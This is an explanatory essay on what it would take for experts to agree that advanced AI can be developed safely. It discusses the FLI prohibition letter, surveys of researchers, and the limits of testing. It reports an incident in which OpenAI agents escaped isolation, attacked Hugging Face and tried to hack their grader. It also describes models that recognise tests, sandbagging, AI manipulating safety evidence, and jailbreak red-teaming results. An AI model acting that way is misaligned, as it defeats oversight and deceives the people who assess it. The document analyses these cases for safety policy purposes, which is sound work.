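# What it would take for experts to agree that advanced AI can be developed safely

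## What does it mean to ask for expert consensus that advanced AI can be developed safely?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories would lift the prohibition only with strong "buy-in" from the public and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Buy-in is a separate condition because people could withhold their consent from a technology that every scientist thought safe. The scientific condition makes the end of a legal ban depend on what experts come to believe.

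The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, launched the letter on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It is unclear how many people have signed since then. The letter's own page showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, 5,000 of them from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. A month earlier, a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's website gave the total as 134,015. The lower figure is probably the better guide because it is more recent and comes with a partial breakdown.

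The launch announcement, now on the institute's site as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell beside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, a papal adviser on AI and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. A coalition like this is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but it is not a scientific consensus. The organisers did not present it as one. They said they wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

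None of the chief executives of the leading American AI companies signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he personally invited all of them. Someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would have signed if not for the effect on his own career. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a milder letter in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. Accepting that AI is dangerous evidently did not lead them to support a ban that only a scientific consensus could end.

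### What the scientific condition asks for

The letter does not describe the scientists whose agreement would count. Tegmark did so in November 2025, in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Shapira's recording, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark asks for independent experts with no money at stake, which excludes anyone who works for the companies. Drug approval works on the same principle. The rule has a drawback for AI, because many of the people who know the strongest systems firsthand work for the firms that built them, and an outside panel would depend on those firms for much of its evidence. It is also unclear which disciplines belong on the panel. Machine-learning researchers know how developers train the systems, but a verdict on safety also draws on computer security and on the experience of people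 who certify hazardous machinery. A workable definition of expert consensus is agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of the people competent to judge it, though somebody must still decide who is competent.

The letter doesn't say what share of experts would make a consensus "broad", and people use the word loosely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed, citing in part a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That share may be enough to show that the worry is respectable, but it would be a strange threshold for declaring superintelligence safe, since 62 per cent of the field could then be unpersuaded.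 The threshold matters a good deal because the letter puts the burden of proof on those who want to build, so the prohibition stays until there is broad consensus. The higher the threshold, the smaller the minority that can keep the prohibition in place. "Broad" could also describe the range of experts who agree, since a large majority drawn from one country or school of thought would be less reassuring than the same majority drawn from several.

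The letter's supporters do not all mean the same thing by "safely". In the launch announcement, Bengio wants AI to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and he includes harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious users. Hardly anything that people build meets that standard. Russell asks for "adequate safety measures". Tegmark's comparisons in the debate suggest a numerical limit. He says that before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, it has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. The three could look at the same evidence about the same system and disagree about whether it is safe.

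Someone also has to choose the numerical limit. Scientists can estimate the probability of a disaster, but they cannot discover how much probability is tolerable, or for what benefit. So experts can only agree that development is safe to a stated standard, which has to be based on something other than scientific findings alone.

"Controllably" adds a requirement that "safely" leaves out. If researchers became convinced that a certain superintelligence would treat people well for ever, but that nobody could switch it off or overrule it, it might be safe, but the prohibition would stand because it would not be controllable. A system could also be controllable but unsafe, if it obeys its operator perfectly and the operator is a terrorist. The institute later endorsed a fuller account of control in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions, religious groups and other campaigners.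 The text on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* states that humans should have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. Whether anyone could do this with a system that outperforms them at nearly everything is in dispute, as Tegmark concedes. If it proves impossible, the temporary prohibition would become permanent.

The most important words in the 2025 letter may be "will be done". The 2026 declaration uses almost the same sentence but says "can be done", which means that somebody knows a way to build superintelligence safely, whereas "will be done" is a prediction about the people who are going to build it. Engineers may agree that a bridge across a strait is feasible and still refuse to walk over one that a contractor built in a hurry. With AI, the developers' conduct is a large part of the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,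 Part 2*, writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong."

On a literal reading of the 2025 wording, scientists would have to vouch for institutions as well as techniques. A consensus that one careful laboratory will develop advanced AI safely does not justify lifting a general prohibition, because that would also free careless laboratories to develop it. Either the permission must cover only the project the experts examined, or the experts must be confident about everyone the change in the law would allow to develop it.

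### Whether the vagueness is a fault

Tegmark says he left the terms undefined on purpose. He gives the example of laws against child pornography, which began with wide agreement that there should be some such law, while experts and legislators settled afterwards who counts as a child. This is a plausible account of how political will forms. But a regulator, unlike a campaign, needs the condition to be defined, and Ball's objections are mostly about what happens when someone has to apply it.

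Ball begins with what would be banned. The letter's preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement uses "most" and Scher and colleagues, who abbreviate artificial superintelligence as ASI, use "all". Ball imagines a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up AI research and reasons about law better than any lawyer. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. It might count as superintelligent if the definition used "most" but not if it used "all". Tegmark answers that the law need not define superintelligence. It can list the harms that society will not accept, such as help with biological weapons or the overthrow of the government, and leave companies to demonstrate that their systems will not cause them. This avoids the problem of definition and also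 extends the question to advanced AI generally, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of the day, including systems that nobody has built yet.

Ball then points out that regulators do not usually ask anyone to prove a negative. The US aviation authority asks manufacturers for positive statements about parts and procedures, such as that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry or that the firm making them manages risk in a certain way. It does not ask for proof that an aircraft will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone can write an equivalent list for a system with almost unlimited uses. Tegmark replies that the authorities need only set the top-level requirement, such as average flight hours until a failure, and can let companies decide how to meet it. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because someone still has to judge whether a company's evidence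 shows that it meets the requirement.

Ball's hardest objection is that researchers can find out whether superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it and studying them under constraint. He argues that a ban on development would forbid this to everyone except a specially sanctioned group, which would then hold a dangerous monopoly. Tegmark's own comparisons to reactors and drugs have different implications here. A reactor builder submits a calculation before construction starts, while a drug company makes the drug first, gives it to volunteers, and seeks approval based on the results. If superintelligence is like a reactor, scientists could reach a consensus from theory and from experience with weaker systems. If it is like a drug, the condition for lifting the ban is close to circular, because the ban stops people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

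### Enough, as opposed to needed

Much of the confusion about what experts agree on comes from failing to distinguish two kinds of condition. A *necessary condition* must be met for development to be safe, but meeting it may not be enough. A *sufficient condition* is enough by itself to make development safe to the stated standard. For example, a safe bridge needs strong enough steel and firm foundations, but a bridge with both can still fall if the wind sets it swaying. An engineer who says that a list of requirements is sufficient is claiming that it covers every serious way the bridge could fail. The corresponding claim for AI, that a set of safety measures covers every serious route to catastrophe, is a *completeness claim*.

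Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Many researchers regard it as necessary for safety, since a superintelligence with its own aims might do enormous damage. It is not sufficient, because a perfectly aligned system would help a user who intended to commit a massacre.

With this distinction in hand, one can separate three claims that often pass for one another:

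1. Experts agree that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. Experts agree that certain precautions are needed.
3. Experts agree that a stated set of precautions is enough.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't name any precautions.

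*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Chinese and Western institutions, including Fudan University, Shanghai AI Lab and Redwood Research, which suggests that people on both sides of a geopolitical divide can agree on the minimum that is needed. But a developer could meet that minimum and still cause a catastrophe. The same is true of the legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026. He says an effective law should have "at least" risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

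Experts would satisfy the scientific condition in the 2025 letter only by agreeing that a stated set of precautions is enough to make development safe. Agreement about danger is a reason to impose a restriction, but not by itself a reason to remove one. A regulator could use agreement about minimum precautions to decide when to refuse permission, but not when to grant it.

However, an expert could accept that some precautions are enough without accepting that the danger is great. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, and someone with that view might consider a short list of safeguards enough. Under the letter's wording, a consensus on safety could form either because researchers found precautions that work against a serious threat or because they came to think the threat was never serious.

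What counts as expert consensus matters a great deal when AI is subject to a *binding restriction*, a legal limit on research or development backed by enforcement. A company can revise a voluntary commitment when its own view of the evidence changes, but it has to persuade someone else to change a binding restriction. Scher and colleagues propose a binding agreement intended to hold until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, which they think could take decades.

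### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies began to say publicly that AI was taking over the work of building AI. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (a figure given by the programmer Simon Willison) published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to the text reproduced by Jack Clark, who signed it. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). No company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

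By September, Amodei thought it was time to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. His other reason was an incident during a test, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering a slowdown. Later that month, according to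 Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, the UN Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing" and Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Amodei proposes slowing AI development but firmly opposes stopping it. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. But a slowdown needs a criterion, much as a ban does. Under his proposal, companies would take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The evaluators would have to know what counts as adequate, and faster progress leaves less time to work that out.

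Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible, which leaves the judgement with a developer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Tegmark's independent experts would have no such stake in the answer, but they would need a stated set of precautions to assess.

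## What do AI researchers agree on today?

Most AI researchers want more safety research, and specialists who answer surveys support nearly every precaution they are asked about, from outside audits to tests for dangerous capabilities. Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Hardly anyone seems to have asked them whether a given set of precautions would be enough, although the prohibition proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter would stay in place until they agreed that one was.

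### Opinions about pace

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. It is unclear how many people took part, how the organisers found them or how they worded the question, so for now the result is weak evidence. The majority would also include people who disagree with each other, because "slowing or stopping" covers both researchers who, like Amodei, want a slowdown but not a halt and those who want a permanent ban.

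In older surveys, AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should be developed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 35 per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 38 per cent chose faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. In a survey from the summer of 2024, four in ten researchers rejected developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

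So a majority in favor of slowing or stopping would be a change, though it is hard to say how large, because a researcher who was content with the pace of 2024 could reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down. Grace's survey included the current speed as an option, and about a quarter of respondents chose it.

### Opinions about danger

Survey results about the danger itself seem to depend heavily on who is asked. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and conclude in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3 per cent put existential risk first among their concerns. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century.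 Grace's respondents fall somewhere in between. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered a version of one of Grace's questions, were far more worried than the researchers.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 published AI researchers, chosen at random from the 2,778 | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
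| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 researchers whose written answers the team classified | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 people who agreed to share their answers | Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | People who chose to attend the event | Grace's question, slightly altered, answered before the event | Median in the 40–60% band, mean 50.5% |

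Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from what the surveys asked. Grace's team asked for a probability, while O'Donovan's team asked people to pick their greatest worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Grace's results show that people hold both kinds of concern at once. More than half of her respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control, inequality and other scenarios warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent also put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

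The London survey is good evidence of which worries about AI come to researchers' minds first. Its respondents worked in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries. Karanam, who read and classified most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). She answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow, because someone who names another worry first may still be concerned about extinction.

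The 3.4 per cent for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam put worries about alignment and control (4 per cent) and loss of human agency (1 per cent) in separate categories. One respondent wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things at least as well as people, "is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which Karanam gives as an example of unspecified fears about safety. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Some answers fell into more than one, so existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together make up at most 8.4 per cent. Even this total is smaller than the share for malicious use alone. Karanam has a fair point that the public debate gives these fears more prominence than most researchers do.

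Wording also matters when everyone is asked for a probability. Grace's team asked a different random group a narrower version of the extinction question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question, even though a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The respondents probably had no settled number and produced one when asked. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent should therefore not be treated as a finding about AI, but the answers do show that many researchers take the possibility of extinction or disempowerment seriously.

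Many optimists and pessimists among the respondents saw some chance of the opposite extreme. Among those who thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

The summit's question has a different problem. It doesn't mention AI, so the median of 25 per cent is not an estimate of the risk from AI alone, although AI was the main subject of the meeting. One attendee's estimate came mostly from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Attendees also understood "disempowerment" in different ways, and some would not count a world run by AI as long as human preferences still shaped it.

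### Who answers these surveys

With the summit survey, however, the choice of respondents probably matters more than the wording of the question. None of the 59 gave a figure below 5 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent. People tend to make a career of preventing catastrophe because they already think one is likely. The organisers invited only some of those people, and some critics complained that they favoured one intellectual circle within the field. The survey shows what that circle thinks, but it would be a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general.

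The Harvard audience is a more extreme case, with a median roughly ten times that of Grace's researchers on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to several causes: the audience was self-selected, it came from a different population, it answered in bands instead of exact numbers, and AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys. The question also had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The result can't be used to determine how much each of these contributed.

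Grace's survey has a better sampling method, because her team invited everyone who had published in a defined set of venues, but only about 15 per cent replied. Suppose 38 per cent of those who replied saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something as bad. The share among everyone invited would then be about 6 per cent if none of the non-respondents held that view, and about 91 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone are not enough to narrow the range.

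The low response rate is one reason to doubt the survey, and critics had others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* appeared after headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines were imprecise, since the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its method, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. Her team sensibly tried to avoid attracting only worried researchers by revealing little about the questions in the invitation and paying people to take part. The team also got a median of 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one year, though the same bias could have been present each time.

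Grace's survey is probably still the best evidence of how likely AI researchers as a whole think a catastrophe is. A large minority of respondents, perhaps half, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at one in ten or higher. Hardly any regulator would accept those odds for a reactor or a bridge. The survey does not show a consensus on any particular number, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates why experts' views are so far apart. The survey is also three years old and predates the acceleration in AI research that led Amodei to call for a slower pace, so researchers' opinions may have changed considerably since.

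### Agreement about precautions

Experts are much closer to unanimous about what developers should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports a spring 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55 per cent) replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On average, they agreed with all 50.

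All but one of the 51 respondents (98 per cent) supported each of five practices: assessing the risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit it, restricting how people may use it, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the survey's statements more strongly on average than those from universities and civil society. That may be the survey's most useful result, because the people who would bear the cost might be expected to be the most reluctant.

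The 51 respondents are a small group that the survey's organisers picked, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. Agreeing was also easy, because nobody had to choose between two practices or say how much delay a practice was worth. Two people can both be counted as endorsing audits even if one believes an audit will catch almost every dangerous model and the other believes it will catch one in ten, which is better than nothing. Respondents also suggested practices that weren't on the list, which indicates that they didn't regard the 50 as complete.

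In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues listed 27 measures from earlier research and asked 76 experts how effective and technically feasible each would be. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This range is an advantage because a machine-learning researcher may know little about what would stop somebody from making a pathogen.

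The experts rated three measures most highly: reporting incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent agreed that each was effective in all four areas of risk that the survey covered. All three are ways of finding out about dangers. An audit improves safety only if somebody can fix the problems it finds, or is willing to withhold the model if nobody can. So the experts agree most strongly about how to look for problems, and we can learn less from their agreement about whether anyone can solve them.

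The experts also chose the combination of measures they would prefer, and more than 40 per cent included each of the three most popular measures. That figure is low for favourites, since more than half of the experts may have left out any one of them. The experts agreed much more strongly on single measures than on which measures belong together, and a regulator deciding whether to let development proceed would need agreement on the combination.

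Grace's team found broad agreement, extending beyond the safety field, that research on reducing the risks of AI should have a higher priority than it does. Researchers can easily support this at almost any level of worry, and without taking a view on whether the research will succeed.

### What experts have signed and written together

A survey collects opinions that people form separately, while people who endorse a joint document all accept the same wording. How much we can learn from their agreement depends on who chose the wording and why.

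The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its 2023 statement on extinction to 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message. The organisers wanted people who agreed about little else to be able to sign. Signatories therefore agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They might put that risk at 1 per cent or at 50, and might disagree about whether companies, governments or anyone at all could reduce it.

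Some direct evidence shows how little a signature can reveal about a signatory's views. In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories, interviewed those who were willing, and described the results in *Why They're Worried* (2023).

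Relatively few of the interviewees feared that AI would soon threaten humanity's existence, although the public had largely read the letter that way. Many were worried about competition between companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about products reaching the public before anybody understood them. Many also doubted that the pause would happen or that six months would achieve much. They signed to draw attention to the problem, or because the letter came close enough to what they believed. The interviewees read and approved the account of their views, so it is unlikely to misrepresent them. However, they were early signatories who agreed to talk, and the thousands who signed later may have had different motives.

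People signed sincerely, but their signatures showed which way they wanted policy to move and little about what they believed. A letter declaring some form of AI safe enough to build could mislead in the same way, because people might also sign it for reasons other than trust in the safeguards. The same caution applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by September and doesn't specify when anyone should use the tools it asks for.

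*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference in April 2025 that brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from the leading American companies and from Chinese universities. A committee that included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University drafted it, collected written and in-person comments from the participants, and revised it until it reflected views they broadly shared.

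The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sets out agreed priorities in three areas: assessing the risks of an AI system, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after their release. Getting rival companies and rival countries to agree on such a list is a considerable achievement. But researchers list a problem as a priority because they haven't solved it yet, so the document reads more as an agreed account of what is missing than as an agreement that anyone can develop advanced AI safely.

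The *International AI Safety Report* is the field's closest equivalent to the assessments that climate scientists write for governments. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advises the writers, who decide what goes in. The report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies, so the agreement it records is mainly about facts. It also notes where experts disagree.

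The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts disagree about whether automating AI research could dramatically speed up progress in the coming decade. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20 per cent. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 8 per cent, but their estimate rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. At least part of the disagreement was therefore about what AI would soon be able to do, which evidence can settle.

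The report appeared in February 2026, only five months before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter about the automation of AI research. Even a careful annual summary can go out of date before the next edition, which is a problem for any law that relies on it to determine whether development is safe.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and was asked for yearly reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. By October 2026 the panel had also produced a paper about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (cited in *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). The title suggests that the panel can respond to an incident within weeks or months, much faster than a yearly report would allow, and that the paper's subject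 is evidence of danger. Without prescribing policy, the panel could still tell governments that a set of safeguards had failed, or that it met a standard they had chosen.

### Whether anyone has asked what would be enough

Neither Grace's team nor O'Donovan's asked researchers which precautions would make advanced AI safe. Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, but someone could support all 50 practices and still expect them to fail. Uuk and colleagues came closest by asking experts which combinations of precautions they preferred, but an expert can prefer one combination without believing it would be enough.

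The participants in the February summit were selected for their concern about AI safety. In memos written for the meeting, they broadly agreed that current safety frameworks and testing methods are necessary but insufficient. They did not agree on what else is needed. They also disagreed about how well alignment work was going, and about whether having AI systems do that work was a strategy or only a hope.

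*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about what the risks are and which methods of dealing with each are most promising. The paper predicts that the survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. But it also predicts that beliefs about the risks will converge as the risks become more apparent, and that direct discussion between experts would speed this up. It suggests that a consensus on sufficient conditions could come in the near future.

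The first part of that forecast is easier to believe than the last. A serious incident can persuade doubters that a danger is real and show that a particular safeguard didn't work, but it cannot show that the remaining safeguards are enough. Experts might therefore agree on the danger but still disagree about the remedy. The proposed survey would not settle whether the safeguards are enough either, because even the most promising method of dealing with a risk may be inadequate. The organisers could easily add a question asking what chance of catastrophe would remain if developers used all of these methods and each worked as intended.

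## Why does agreement on necessary safety measures not show that they are sufficient?

Suppose every expert agrees that nobody can develop advanced AI safely without outside audits, constant monitoring and secure containment. Their agreement doesn't establish that development is safe once all three are in place, which is what a regulator needs to know before lifting a restriction.

Experts who agree that measures A, B and C are necessary can conclude that they are sufficient only by adding the claim that together they make catastrophe by every serious route unlikely enough to meet the chosen standard. That claim can be false because nobody listed one of the routes, or because one of the measures works less well than the experts think.

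Three experts might all insist on measures A, B and C without any of them thinking that these are enough. One might also want a reliable way to read a model's goals, another might want international inspections, and the third might think that nothing now known would be enough. The measures they all support are those on every expert's list, but a list that satisfied everyone would have to include whatever any of them considered essential. Consulting more experts therefore tends to shorten the first list and lengthen the second. Experts who write a document by consensus usually keep what none of them objects to, which is a reason to expect the measures in it to be insufficient.

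### Why completeness is hard to establish for AI

Anyone who claims the list is complete is claiming that no serious route to catastrophe lies outside it. For an old technology, a long accident record helps support this claim, because investigators who rarely find a new kind of failure can estimate how often another will appear. But each generation of AI can do things the last one could not, and some of those things open new routes to catastrophe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

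The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a useful case because OpenAI had partly foreseen it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

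More than a year earlier, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had warned that a model able to bypass isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI had already identified the danger, but it was wrong about which model had become able to bypass these controls. A claim that a list of safety measures is complete therefore has to cover developers' errors about their own systems as well as dangers that nobody has imagined.

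### How far clean tests go

Suppose a developer tests a set of precautions by putting a system through *n* independent trials, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would produce no failures less than one time in twenty, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

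A thousand clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. To show that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if the system fails once along the way. That may be feasible for short questions to a chatbot, since computers can run and grade thousands at a time. For an agent that spends a day on each task, three million trials would take more than 8,000 years of running time, which the developer would have to spread over many copies of the agent.

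The rule also assumes that the trials contain the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose one use in a thousand is of a kind the tests never included, and the system fails in a tenth of those cases. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the three million trials indicated. Running more trials of the same kind would not reveal these failures.

This problem is worst for misuse, because attackers look for situations that the testers missed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025), who gave well-motivated testers a fixed amount of time to make a system produce harmful content. After a combined 3,000 hours, the testers had succeeded in many individual cases, but none of them had succeeded in all ten cases. In an open public challenge, several people found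 strategies that worked on all ten within five days. The 3,000 hours of testing were decent evidence of what those testers could do in the time they had, but a poor guide to what a larger group could do, and a model on general release faces a far larger group.

### Systems that recognise tests

Unlike a bridge, which carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI system that can tell tests from real use could behave well in tests and badly in use. Even three million clean trials of such a system would be evidence only of how it behaves in tests. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot guarantee protection against misaligned models, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

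Suppose, for illustration, that experts see a 10 per cent chance that a new model would do something seriously harmful in real use, and that a harmless model always passes the tests. If the tests would catch a harmful model nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of harm from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If a harmful model usually recognises the tests, so that they would catch it only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent. The developer sees the same results in both cases. To interpret them, it has to know how often the model mistakes a test for real use, and a model that conceals its behaviour might conceal that too.

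OpenAI's framework addresses a related problem, *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently on a test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI would either find a testing method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Assuming high ability is reasonable when ability is uncertain, since the developer can add safeguards to match. This approach helps much less when the developer is uncertain about what the model is inclined to do, because assuming the worst would mean relying entirely on containing and monitoring the model.

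Tests can also become less useful as models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it repeated a point from the model's system card (the testing report that accompanies a release), that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Ruling it out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

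In its July policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Experts who relied on the assessment would then need reasons to trust the systems that helped write it, and whether such systems can be trusted is close to what the experts were trying to establish.

### Safeguards that fail together

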